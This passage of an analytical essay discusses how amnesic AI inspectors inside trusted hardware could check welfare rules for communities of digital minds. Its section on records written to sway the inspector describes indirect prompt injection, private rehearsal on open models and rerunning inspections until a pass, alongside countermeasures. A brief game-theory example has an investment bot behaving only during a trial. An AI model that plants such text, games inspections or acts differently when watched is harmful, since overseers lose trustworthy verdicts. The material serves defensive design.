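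Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden data centres out of scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies could help find them. These methods need little new technology, but it's unclear how well they work because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Hiding a group of digital minds might take very few human accomplices, and the minds themselves, who would be the best witnesses, couldn't leave or contact anyone.

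### Checking that nothing else is running

*Auditor in a box* distinguishes a *positive commitment*, proof that an approved process is running, from a *negative commitment*, proof that nothing else is going on. An automatic check could show every week that the pause control works on the computers connected to it, but it could not by itself show that the community has no other computers.

The essay proposes giving an outside auditor broad access for a limited time. The auditor would learn how the organisation works, decide which questions matter, and turn them into automatic checks that might release one bit a week. The auditor would return periodically to confirm that the checks were still connected to the live system and to look for new questions. The first step has a precedent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has placed a researcher inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses.

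Using a human auditor seems the most practical answer to the completeness problem, but the auditor will remember what they see, and the amnesic inspector was supposed to make such a person unnecessary. The community could reduce the harm by letting the auditor trace where each log comes from without reading any residents' messages. But the community could disconnect some computers the day after the auditor leaves, so at least some visits should be unannounced.

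Between visits, outsiders could rely partly on remote attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an AI model that examines private code inside a TEE and ties its findings to the code's hash. Anyone who later receives an attested output from code with that hash knows that the findings apply to that code. Similarly, an inspector could approve the program that controls pauses, and each computer could attest that it was running the approved version. The returning auditor would still have to look for computers that had provided no attestation.

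### Rowstron's trial

Rowstron's trial on 21 published codebases gives some evidence of how well an AI inspector judges the files it does receive. Each codebase accompanied a research paper, and the inspector was asked five questions. The first two were whether the code implemented what the paper described, and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. The other three were about the code alone: whether it seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct.

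When a codebase is paired with the right paper, the expected answer to each of the first two questions is "yes". The system gave that answer 37 times out of 42. The five exceptions came from four codebases, and a human check suggested that the system was right in all five cases. One codebase lacked operating system changes that the paper's method needed, and another had none of the phone software that the paper discussed. A third, StreamBox, lacked the main parts of the system in the paper, which led to two of the exceptions.

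The fourth codebase lacked the scripts for the paper's experiments, possibly because the researchers kept them in a separate version of the code that the paper mentions. A community that followed the rule could similarly fail an inspection if it showed the inspector the wrong folder.

Rowstron then repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase, and all 42 answers to the first two questions were "no". This is a good result, but the test was small, and it was easy because the papers described quite different systems. A system that missed 13% of mismatches would still have about a 5% chance of catching 21 in a row. An early draft of Rowstron's own paper accidentally provided a harder test. It described limits on questions, but those limits were not yet in the code, and the system detected that they were missing.

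The other three questions were only about the code, so the wrong papers should not have affected them, but 18 of the 63 answers to them (29%) changed. Rowstron gives the figure as less than 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. Eight of the changes were on the question about cryptography, which sounds the most factual of the three, and five of those were between "yes" and "no". Rowstron thinks the changed answers were mostly borderline and suggests asking for probabilities instead of single words. Many questions about welfare, such as whether a remark was a threat, would probably be borderline too.

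For comparison, Rowstron gave the code, papers and verdicts to Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool. It agreed with all 42 answers to the first two questions and disagreed with 11 of the other 63. In one case, the system had reported insecure home-made cryptography that the tool could not find. In another, the system had called StreamBox's code complete, but the tool found empty source files. The system had already concluded that StreamBox's main parts were missing, but it contradicted itself because it carried nothing over from one question to the next. An inspector should therefore probably keep its memory until the whole inspection is over.

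The comparison was not very independent, because the tool had access to the verdicts and seems to have run the same Gemini model as the inspector. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

The audits took only about 20 to 85 minutes each, but they ran on an emulated trusted execution environment, and nobody tested whether the inspector forgot what it had seen. The programmers had also written their code for other people to use, not to fool an inspector, so the trial could not show how the system would handle deliberate deception.

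### Records written to sway the inspector

A language model receives both its instructions and the records it is judging as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. Someone who controls the records can therefore include passages meant to change the verdict, a technique called *indirect prompt injection*. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such passages out without making the audit less accurate, because the inspector has to read the files as they are.

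Manipulating the inspector is easier if it uses an open model, because a dishonest community can rehearse on its own copy. *Auditor in a box* points out that such manipulation rarely works reliably at the first attempt. A private copy would let the community make its failed attempts in secret.

The essay suggests approving several models and choosing one at random for each inspection. A passage that fooled only one of five models would then work one time in five. Alternatively, each side could install its own secret detector for manipulative text. The community could not test passages against a detector it had never seen. To prevent a detector from being used to steal records, the parties would let it only read them and release a very short answer.

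Rowstron's protocol relies more on deterrence, because a community that plants manipulative text creates lasting evidence against itself. The community has to plant the text before the inspection begins, since later changes would alter the hashes. A formal check of the protocol also confirmed that if the inspector reads such text and the outside party accepts the verdict, the text is part of the record that both the inspector and the community signed.

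The evidence matters only if somebody looks at it, but the community keeps the record, and outsiders may never have grounds to demand it. Rowstron suggests that the outside party could ask the inspector whether the files contain any sign of manipulation. This would probably catch clumsy attempts, but text that can change the inspector's other answers might change this one too. Signed records would also have much less effect on a community that no court could reach.

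### Trying again until the inspector passes

A human inspector who failed the community on Monday would be suspicious if it asked for another inspection on Tuesday. An amnesic inspector would start afresh. Suppose it misses a violation 5% of the time, and a community that breaks the rule can run it repeatedly without anyone noticing. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in 50 attempts is

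1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Fourteen attempts are enough for a better than even chance. The community would then show outsiders the pass and say nothing about the failures.

Real attempts would not be fully independent, because an inspector that detects an obvious threat once will probably detect it again. But Rowstron's trial suggests that borderline answers can vary a lot between runs. The parties could remove the randomness from the model so that it always gave the same answer to the same records, but the community could still get different answers by slightly changing the records between attempts.

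Repeated attempts are easier to hide in some designs than in others. In Rowstron's protocol, the outside party questions the inspector directly and would notice if the questioning had to start again. If the inspector instead works alone and sends out only a final verdict, outsiders can't tell how many verdicts came before it.

One remedy is a *single-use ticket*, a new random number that the outside party issues for each agreed inspection. The outside party accepts only one verdict carrying that number. In Rowstron's protocol the community issues the ticket, which prevents anyone from reusing an old session but doesn't limit how many new sessions the community can start. Even if the outside party issued the ticket, the community could run the inspector several times with the same number and submit only the verdict it liked. To prevent this, the inspector would need a way to check whether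 an earlier run had used the ticket.

Some secure hardware includes a *monotonic counter*, a number that can only go up. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains how a program can use one. Each time the program saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value with the saved state. When it restarts, it compares the stored value with the counter. If someone has restored an older state to wipe out a failed attempt, the two numbers differ.

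They can also differ after an ordinary crash, and the program can't determine the cause. A strict rule would punish an honest community for a power cut, but under a lenient one, a dishonest community could cut the power whenever an inspection was going badly.

Counters also don't prevent a host from running several copies of the program at once. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) warns that developers often overlook this. It adds that hardware counters are not available in the cloud for SGX, one of Intel's TEE technologies. *No Forking Way* (2023) describes systems in which a group of TEEs on different machines tracks state for other programs, but an attacker may be able to copy the group itself during setup.

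It may be simpler to keep the count of inspections outside the inspector, in a public register. Rowstron's inspector creates a new pair of keys every time it starts. The register could approve only one of these keys for each ticket, and the inspector could refuse to read any records until its key was approved. A second copy would have a different key, so it would need a new ticket, which everyone could see. The register would still show that the inspection took place after the inspector had forgotten the community's records.

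The register has to list attempts as they begin. *Attestable Audits* proposes a public registry of audit results, but if submission were voluntary, a community could leave out its failures. The parties would also have to decide how to treat unfinished attempts. If they allowed two restarts for technical faults, a community that faked both faults would get three attempts and about a 14% chance of a false pass.

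A register can't prevent private rehearsal, but rehearsal is less useful when the inspector's mistakes are random. After 50 practice runs, the community would still have only one official attempt, with a 5% chance of a false pass. Rehearsal is more dangerous if the mistakes are consistent, because the community can find one in private and exploit it in the official attempt.

### Why most failing verdicts could be wrong

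Even if the community gets only one attempt and doesn't cheat, outsiders need to know how common violations are before they can interpret a verdict. Suppose an inspector examines 1,000 communities, of which 1% break the rule. It detects 95% of violations and wrongly fails 5% of the communities that keep the rule. On average, the results would be:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities that break the rule | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
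| Communities that keep the rule | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 failing verdicts, about one in six, are correct. If outsiders cut off trade after every failing verdict, most of the communities they punished would be innocent.

A pass is much more reliable in this example, since only about one passing community in 1,900 is breaking the rule. But that reliability depends on limiting the number of attempts. If every community could try 50 times in secret, about nine of the ten violators would pass, along with nearly all the others. The chance that a passing community was breaking the rule would then be about 0.9%, compared with 1% before the inspection, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from a pass.

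A fail is more likely to be correct when outsiders already have grounds for suspicion. If they inspected only communities that former residents had complained about, and 20% of these were breaking the rule, about 83% of the failing verdicts would be correct. Routinely inspecting every community has other advantages, such as deterring violations, but outsiders should then treat a fail as a reason to investigate further.

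That investigation could include a second inspection. In the original example, if the second inspector had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 78% of the communities that failed both inspections would be breaking the rule. The same model would probably repeat its mistake on the same ambiguous message, so the second inspection should use a different model or a person.

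A false alarm rate of 5% is also hard to achieve, because finding a violation in any one resident's records fails the whole community. If the inspector wrongly found a violation for one resident in 1,000, independently for each resident, about 63% of innocent communities with 1,000 residents would fail. To keep this below 5%, the inspector would have to make this mistake for fewer than about one resident in 19,500. No result in Rowstron's trial suggests that current systems are that accurate on questions of judgement.

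### Appeals

With so many possible false alarms, the parties need a way to correct them. *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeals procedure for a party that an inspector has wrongly flagged. The party has a limited time to submit one of two kinds of evidence. It can make a small correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelling that caused the alarm, and run the check again. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would show that the alarm was a mistake, such as whether an apparent reference to a public figure is actually the internal name of a product.

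The appeal takes place inside the box, under instructions both parties have signed. This is meant to stop the inspected party from using an appeal to smuggle data out, and the other side from using it to widen the investigation. In the example inspection, the community could ask the inspector to check whether management had already cancelled the project the resident lost after pausing. If the inspector found a genuine cancellation notice, it could withdraw the fail without showing the notice to outsiders.

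A dishonest community could appeal with one excuse after another until the inspector accepted one. The essay therefore adds a public *ledger* that nobody can edit, in which the box records every appeal, every rejection and every question it refused to answer. When an appeal succeeds, a model inside the box adds a summary of a few words, such as a note that someone corrected a name. An honest party's record should contain an occasional quick correction, while a party that keeps looking for a weakness will leave a long trail of rejections. The entries also give outsiders some information about the community, so the parties should count them when they set a query budget.

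The procedure in *Auditor in a box* assumes that a party can produce exonerating evidence if the alarm was false but not if it was true. The essay concludes that the procedure can therefore settle practically any dispute, and that designers can make the inspector more sensitive, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer violations.

The assumption is reasonable for misspellings and product names, but less so for welfare. An innocent supervisor may have cancelled the project in a conversation that nobody recorded. If the inspector misreads a joke as a threat, the only proof may be private memories that two residents don't want anyone to examine. A guilty community could also forge a cancellation notice. Hashes would help, because a notice the community had committed to before the inspection would be much more convincing than one that appeared afterwards.

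The value of appeals depends heavily on how often the assumption holds. Suppose 90% of the innocent communities in the earlier example win their appeals, and 10% of the guilty ones win with false evidence. About 63% of the remaining fail verdicts would then be correct, compared with 16% before. If only half of the innocent communities could find the evidence, the figure would be about 26%, and a more sensitive inspector would lower it further.

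An appeal also requires someone to know what caused the alarm, which means opening the encrypted log. If an independent body opened the log to protect whoever had complained, it would have to ask the community for evidence without revealing which resident the case concerned.

The appeals procedure doesn't help an outside party that suspects a false pass, because there is no alarm to dispute. If a former resident later describes abuse, the outside party could use that testimony to justify a new inspection. The new inspector could compare the testimony with the old records if the community had kept them and their hashes still matched.

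## Why the ability to forget can make inspection acceptable

Tickets, registers and appeals are useful only if the community lets an inspector in. It has little reason to do so if outsiders can later use whatever the inspector saw.

### The disclosure paradox

People who sell information face a problem similar to that of the spy with the list of names. Once a buyer has seen enough of the information to judge its value, she has no need to pay for it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. A buyer who can't look first may offer the average price for information of that kind, and so miss items worth more. Arrow thought the law could only partly protect sellers, because using information tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

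The paradox may prevent many deals. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking investment, which observed that many partnerships never form because founders may fear that an investor will copy their idea.

Like those founders, the community has evidence that outsiders could use against it. If it shows nothing, outsiders may assume it treats its residents about as well as the average community, which is unfair if it treats them better.

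The community's problem is easier than the inventor's in one respect. An inventor is selling the information itself, so a buyer who accepts the deal has to keep it. The outside party needs only the verdict, so the inspector can forget everything else whether the community passes or fails.

### A pill for forgetting

Game theorists describe what a player knows using *information sets*, which are groups of situations that the player can't tell apart. A player has *perfect recall* if it never loses information, which means that all the situations in each set follow from the same series of observations and choices by that player.

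In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun relax this assumption with a hypothetical pill called X. Suppose one player chooses A or B and a second player sees the choice. The second player has two information sets, one for each choice. Taking the pill merges them, so the second player must act without knowing whether the first chose A or B. The second player remembers taking the pill but can't recover the lost memory, and the other players see that the second player has taken it.

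An example that Schlegel and Sun credit to the computer engineer Wei Dai shows why a seller might want such a pill. A shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it equally on both days. The shopkeeper knows only that this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a customer who buys then will face a higher price on the second. Customers expect this, so they hold back unless the first price is low. The shopkeeper's best first price is 0.3. Customers who value the item at 0.6 or more buy it, and pay 0.6 the next day. The rest refuse, and the price stays at 0.3. A customer whose value is exactly 0.6 gains 0.3 either way. Overall, 40% of customers pay 0.9 across the two days, 30% pay 0.3 and 30% pay nothing, so the shopkeeper's expected revenue is

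0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

Schlegel and Sun give the same total, but their printed calculation swaps the 40% and the first 30%, which would make it 0.39.

A shopkeeper who forgets the first day charges 0.5 on both days. Half the customers buy on both days, so the expected revenue is 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. *The Curse of Knowledge* reaches a similar conclusion in another model, where a monopolist earns more by not collecting information about its customers. In the shopkeeper's case, however, forgetting raises revenue but leaves customers worse off. Their average gain (value minus price) over the two days falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

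The shopkeeper would earn even more by pretending to forget. Customers who believed the pretence and valued the item at 0.5 or more would buy it at 0.5 on the first day. On the second day, the shopkeeper could offer the others a price of 0.25, which half of them would accept, and the expected revenue would rise to 0.5625. Customers therefore shouldn't rely on a promise to forget, and the pill works only if they see the shopkeeper take it. Whoever controls an inspector faces the same temptation, so the community needs evidence that the inspector's memory has been erased.

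Forgetting can also benefit both sides. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) imagine in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that Alice tries out an investment bot before trusting it with her money. If the bot cheats during the trial, she leaves with a little compensation. A bot that can't remember whether the trial is over has a reason to behave, because it might still be in the trial and get caught. Alice can therefore trust it, and both of them make money. A bot with a perfect memory would behave during the trial and then steal the money, so Alice would refuse to use it. Similarly, an inspector that forgets couldn't use memories of rehearsals to recognise a real inspection, although something in the records might reveal that it was real.

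### An agreement that deletes itself

Stephenson and colleagues replace the pill with a TEE. Their *NDAI agreement* is named after the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which people promise to keep a secret.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's help and 40 without it. If the inventor explains it, the investor can take the idea without paying. The inventor therefore keeps quiet and earns 40, and the investor earns nothing. Under an NDAI agreement, each side sends an AI agent into a TEE, where the inventor's agent explains the invention in full and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention and the payment. If either refuses, it deletes the whole session.

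The agents split the extra 60 evenly, so the investor pays 70 and gains 30. More generally, if the invention is worth *ω* with investment and a fraction *α* of that without it, the price is

*ω*(1 + *α*)/2.

Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium if the TEE is secure enough for an invention of that value and the agents serve their owners faithfully.

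They also consider imperfect security. The inventor can divide the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that stealing it requires *k* of them to collude. If the chance of catching the group is *d* and each member would then lose *C*, theft doesn't pay as long as

(1 − *d*) × *ω*/*k* ≤ *d* × *C*.

In their rough estimate, three of five providers would have to collude, they would have a 4.4% chance of being caught, and each would lose $7.5 billion in future business if they were. On those assumptions, the arrangement could protect a secret worth about $1 billion.

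An inventor whose secret is worth more than the TEEs can protect would reveal only part of it. If the invention were worth 100 and the TEEs could protect only 60, the inventor would reveal that much for a price of 42 and develop the rest alone for another 16. The total of 58 is less than the 70 from revealing everything with full protection, but more than the 40 from developing everything alone.

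The community can't easily make this compromise, because the welfare floor covers every resident and an inspector that saw only 60% of the records couldn't honestly report a pass. The billion-dollar estimate also depends on providers having a huge business to lose. If each stood to lose only $10 million, the limit would fall to about $1.4 million.

Stephenson and colleagues explain why the agents should see the whole invention instead of cryptographic proofs of selected facts. A buyer looking for a forklift might accept proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and end up with an elephant. Proof that nobody had overridden a pause could mislead an outside party in the same way.

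Real agents make mistakes, so Stephenson and colleagues limit what the investor's agent can spend and let the inventor's agent reject low offers. In one example, the most valuable invention is worth 1 and the inventor should receive 60% of an invention's value. Without a spending limit, using the agent is worthwhile for the investor only if the agent's largest possible random error is below 0.4. A spending limit raises that threshold to 0.6.

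### Buyers that read and forget

An earlier experiment tested whether AI buyers choose better when they can inspect information before buying it. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated marketplace that sold passages from 725 research papers. A buyer agent received a question and a budget. Seller agents offered it whole passages with prices, and the buyer read them, bought the ones it wanted and erased the rest.

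The researchers had generated each question from a particular passage, so they knew which one the agent should buy. GPT-4 bought that passage alone about 17% more often when it could read the text than when it could see only the titles. The improvement was about 18% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-3.5. In a separate test with Llama 2, agents that saw only titles stopped giving better answers once they had spent about $50 in simulated money. Agents that could read the text first gave better answers than those agents, especially at higher spending.

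These models are now very old, and the marketplace software did the erasing. Nobody tried to smuggle a passage out, so the experiment shows the benefit of inspecting before buying but doesn't show that the forgetting was secure.

A buyer that reads everything on offer can still be misled by what the seller leaves out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of information raises the buyer's estimate to 40%, and a second piece, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. A seller paid for how much the information seems to help has a reason to hide the second piece. The paper's solution lets the buyer's agent look for further information about each offer before deciding, and keep what it buys for the final decision. A community could similarly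 show an inspector a flattering record without its context.

### When the community would accept

The community's decision can be reduced to a simple model. Let *V* be the value of certification, *q* the chance that the inspection leaks the community's secrets, and *L* the loss if it does. The community should accept if

*V* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose certification would bring in $2 million of extra trade and a leak would cost $100 million. The community should accept inspection if the chance of a leak is below 2%. Evidence that lowers its estimate from 5% to 1% would therefore change its decision, while a much larger drop from 50% to 5% would not. A further drop from 1% to 0.1% would reduce expected losses by another $900,000, but the community would already have accepted at 1%.

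If a thief could use the leak to copy the residents, the community might put the loss at $10 billion. It would accept inspection only if the chance of a leak were below one in 5,000, and few available methods could support such a confident estimate. The community could also reduce the potential loss by letting the inspector see less, and halving that loss would double the acceptable chance of a leak.

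The model so far assumes that an honest community will pass. Suppose instead that a false fail would cost it $10 million. With a 5% chance of a false fail, the expected value of the inspection before counting leaks is

0.95 × $2 million − 0.05 × $10 million = $1.4 million,

so the community should accept only if the chance of a leak is below 1.4%. If the chance of a false fail were above one in six, the community should refuse even an inspector that was certain to forget.

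The community also has to interpret the evidence sensibly, which AI agents may not do. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to act for an inventor and answer a buyer's questions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it disclosed. The average score was 0.303 when the agents were told there was no TEE, 0.445 when the prompt merely claimed there was one, and 0.468 when an attestation check also passed. It fell to 0.091 when the check failed.

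On average, an unsupported claim had much more effect than the evidence for it. The models also varied widely. A passing check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.237 to 0.640 but cut GPT-4o's by about 71%. The attestation was simulated, and newer models may respond differently. But a community that let agents like these decide might admit an unsafe inspector because of a promise, or reject a safe one despite good evidence.

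### What forgetting costs

Berker and colleagues show that there is no general limit to how much a player can lose by forgetting. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one kind of loss with a version of Battleship. The player remembers hits but forgets misses, and so may fire at the same empty square again. The game represents a search for suitable people, such as blood donors, by an AI that has to forget the medical details of everyone it rejects.

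A forgetful inspector could waste effort in the same way. Suppose it examines 100 of the community's 1,000 residents each year. If it remembered whom it had examined, it could cover everyone in ten years. If it forgot and chose at random each year, it would probably miss about 350 of them in that time. The community could keep a list of the residents examined, but it would then know who was still due. An encrypted list that only the next approved inspector could open would hide this from the community, but it would let the inspector remember something.

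Gradual changes are also harder to notice. If residents made five complaints one year, ten the next and twenty the year after, each total might be low enough to pass, and no inspector would see that complaints were doubling.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a similar conflict in commercial AI services. If nothing derived from users' prompts can leave a TEE, the provider struggles to monitor safety or diagnose faults. The paper proposes that the service first record what it will disclose and to whom, and then release only that. An inspector could release yearly totals of complaints under the same rule, though the community would lose some privacy.

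### When refusal looks like guilt

In the admission model, a community loses nothing by refusing an inspection, but outsiders may take a refusal as a sign that the community has something to hide. In the classic economic argument, the best communities accept an inspection to distinguish themselves from the rest. Outsiders then think less of those that refuse, so the next best accept too, and this process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only the worst still refuse.

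*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces the argument to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981 and gives two reasons why unravelling may stop early. Disclosure may have drawbacks, or outsiders may not know whether the silent party has anything to disclose. For a community, one drawback is the risk of a leak. Better evidence that the inspector forgets gives the community less reason to fear a leak, so a refusal becomes more suspicious.

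Suppose 10 of 1,000 communities break the rule and all 10 refuse inspection. If leaks are a serious risk, 60% of the 990 honest communities might refuse too. Only about 1.7% of the refusals would come from violators, so outsiders could infer very little from a refusal. If, with better technology, all but 1% of the honest communities accepted, about half of the refusals would come from violators.

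This can push an honest community into an inspection that it expects to lose by. The table uses the earlier figures of $2 million for certification and $100 million for a leak, ignores false fails, and assumes that being thought guilty would cost $10 million:

| Chance of a leak | Expected result of accepting | Choice if refusal carries no blame | Choice if refusal looks like guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
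| 20% | −$18 million | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5% | −$3 million | Refuse | Accept |
| 1% | +$1 million | Accept | Accept |

At 5%, the community accepts because losing $3 million is better than losing $10 million. It would be better off with an inspector so leaky that nobody expected honest communities to accept it. Between 2% and 12%, what outsiders expect can be self-fulfilling. If they expect honest communities to refuse, refusal carries no blame, so those communities refuse. Honest communities that are expected to accept do so to avoid suspicion, which makes the inspection hardly voluntary.

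*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that costs prevent complete unravelling only if they are so high that some parties would rather be thought the worst than disclose. A community whose residents could be copied might meet that condition. It would then keep refusing inspection, and outsiders would group it with the violators.

Accepting an inspection doesn't prove innocence either. If outsiders treat a refusal as harshly as a failed inspection, a violator does no worse by accepting an inspector that sometimes makes mistakes, unless it also fears a leak. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) describes a related effect in which marginal companies disclose more when investors interpret disclosures imperfectly, making it easier for weaker companies to pass for stronger ones.

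The parties could make refusals less revealing by randomly cancelling some inspections and not announcing which communities had refused. In the example where half of the refusals came from violators, cancelling 10% of inspections would mean that only about 8% of the communities without a verdict were violators. This would protect an honest community with unusually valuable secrets, but it would protect violators equally. The alternative is to make inspection compulsory, so that agreeing to it reveals nothing. The honest community would then have to accept the risk of a leak even if that risk outweighed anything it could gain.

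## Who controls the inspector, and the ethical objections

An inspection can be wrong to carry out even if it is accurate, leaks nothing and keeps no record. Suppose a digital mind escapes from an owner who has been mistreating it, and the owner's government asks whether anyone in the community is hiding it. The inspector reads every resident's messages, reports "yes" and forgets the rest. The government has learned only what it asked, but it can now cut off the community's electricity until someone hands the fugitive over.

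### Who writes the question

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) separates the goals of an information flow from the means of achieving them, and deals only with the means. In its example, the designers of an election first decide that the public should know the vote count and that nobody should know how anyone else voted. Then they look for a tool that achieves this, such as the secret ballot. An inspector that forgets is also a means, so using one can't settle whether outsiders should learn the answer to their question.

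A good tool could even make bad questions more common. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) that democracies protect their citizens partly by making searches difficult. American police who want a wiretap in a criminal case must show that it is essentially a last resort, and they must stop listening when a conversation is unrelated to crime. An inspector that reads a million messages overnight and releases one word removes most of that difficulty. It also spares bystanders the exposure that might have turned the public against the search.

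In the running example, the outside party would probably want a broad question, and the community's government would want a narrow one that it was sure to pass. The residents might want to ask something neither side had thought of, such as whether they are free to leave. If both the outside party and the government have to sign the inspection plan, neither can secretly change the question. But they could still make a deal at the residents' expense, in which the outsiders drop the question about leaving in return for better terms of trade.

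Requiring a third signature from the residents would help, but it is hard to hold a fair vote when someone can copy the voters. A government could win by making a thousand copies of a loyal supporter. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of brain emulations, Hanson (2016) expects that giving each emulation one vote would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by how fast each mind runs would be more feasible but would require intrusive monitoring, which may be what the residents are voting on.

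A signature also shows that someone agreed, but not why. An outside party that supplies the community's electricity could probably get a signature on almost any question. Publishing the rules and requiring a six-month delay before a new question takes effect would give residents and foreign critics time to object. A narrow machine such as Kowitt's neutron circuit is also harder to misuse than a language model, because anyone who controls the model's instructions can change its question by typing a sentence.

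### Phones that search themselves

This fear that the question will expand is central to the dispute over *client-side scanning*, in which software on a person's own device searches it for forbidden material. End-to-end encryption prevents the company that carries a message from reading it. Some governments and police forces therefore want devices to search messages and photos before encrypting them, mainly to find images of child sexual abuse.

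Apple proposed the first production system in August 2021. Child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, would supply *perceptual hashes* of known abuse images. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes a picture. The phone would compare these hashes with those of photos being uploaded to Apple's cloud storage. Apple would learn nothing until an account had thirty matches. Its servers would then check low-resolution versions of the matching photos with a second, secret hash, and an employee would review them before Apple reported anyone. To stop any one country from adding its own targets, Apple would include a hash only if organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it.

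This was a careful design, and Abelson and colleagues credit Apple with using top technical talent. Their main objection is that only policy confined the search to images of abuse. The system could search for a protest photo just as well. Apple could lower the threshold of thirty matches, and two friendly governments, such as Russia's and Belarus's, could agree to supply the same hashes. Apple had already yielded to political pressure by moving its Chinese users' data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and by removing a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

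Outsiders would also struggle to detect an expansion, because the law forbids publishing the images behind the hashes. An attacker could alter an abuse image so that its hash also matched a political photo, and the organisations might approve it in good faith. Abelson and colleagues cite Green Dam, software that China required on all new PCs from 2009. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. Its code was so faulty that any website a user visited could take control of the computer.

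According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the IWF replies that the technology for matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about what a scan reveals, since it should reveal almost nothing about people whose photos don't match, but it doesn't address who chooses the targets. Defenders could add that Apple can already install anything through a software update, so a government able to force it to extend the list of images to match could also force it to build a scanner. But a company can more easily refuse to build a scanner than refuse to add an entry to a list it already uses.

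Apple delayed the launch after researchers published ways to fool its hash function. In December 2022 the blogger Michael Tsai wrote that the company had abandoned the plan, in a post he later linked from *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

By then the argument had moved to the European Union, where the Commission proposed a law in 2022 that included scanning encrypted content. Critics call it Chat Control. In November 2025 the member governments agreed on a version without an explicit duty to scan all private messages. A temporary law that allowed companies to scan voluntarily expired on 3 April 2026, but CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the EU has since reinstated it until 3 April 2028. The renewal gave opponents some leverage. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse*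 (2026), members voted in July to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, and the renewed law does so.

The expiry date therefore forced supporters to argue their case again, and they won on narrower terms. An inspection plan could similarly lapse every year unless everyone signed it again. This protection weakens if renewal becomes routine, or if a temporary power becomes permanent, as the Commission and the member governments now want for voluntary scanning.

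The permanent law was still unsettled on 5 December 2026, although negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted content out of it. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side of the talks, to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning.

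At least nine governments want companies to be able to look for known images, new images and adults grooming children. The Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific suspects, with approval in advance. Breyer (2026), a campaigner, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

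One advantage of a welfare inspection over these schemes is that the parties can publish the whole question. They would lose some of this advantage if each side could install a secret detector for manipulative text, because the other side couldn't tell whether it also detected something else.

### What follows a fail

If outsiders punish a community on the verdict alone, its secrets stay safe even when it fails the inspection. But the outsiders can't help the victim, and most of the communities they punish may be innocent. The alternative is *stepwise disclosure*, in which each finding allows a little more information to be released, as in Drexler's sketch of threat detection.

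Apple's design worked this way, and its threshold of thirty matches shows how the approach can prevent false alarms. If the scan wrongly matched one photo in 100,000, a customer with 10,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but thirty false matches would be practically impossible if the errors were independent. The same threshold would make no sense for a welfare floor, because it would ignore the first twenty-nine mistreated residents. The parties would have to reduce false alarms by repeating the inspection instead.

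A plan could specify these steps:

1. After a fail, a different model repeats the inspection.
2. If the community fails again, the inspector tells an independent panel which part of the rule it broke.
3. The panel reads the relevant messages with the names removed.
4. If the panel is convinced, people go in to help the victim.

If the earlier error rates hold and the two inspections make mistakes independently, the second inspection would cut the number of failing communities from 59 in 1,000 to 11 or 12. People would then read private messages from only those communities, two or three of which would be innocent. That is a serious intrusion on the innocent communities, but a much smaller one overall than having people read messages from all 59.

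The delay between steps also gives a guilty government time to delete the victim. In Rowstron's protocol, the community countersigns each answer, so it would learn of a failing answer before the outside party did. The plan could require the community to keep every resident running or safely stored until the last step ends, and could treat a disappearance as a violation.

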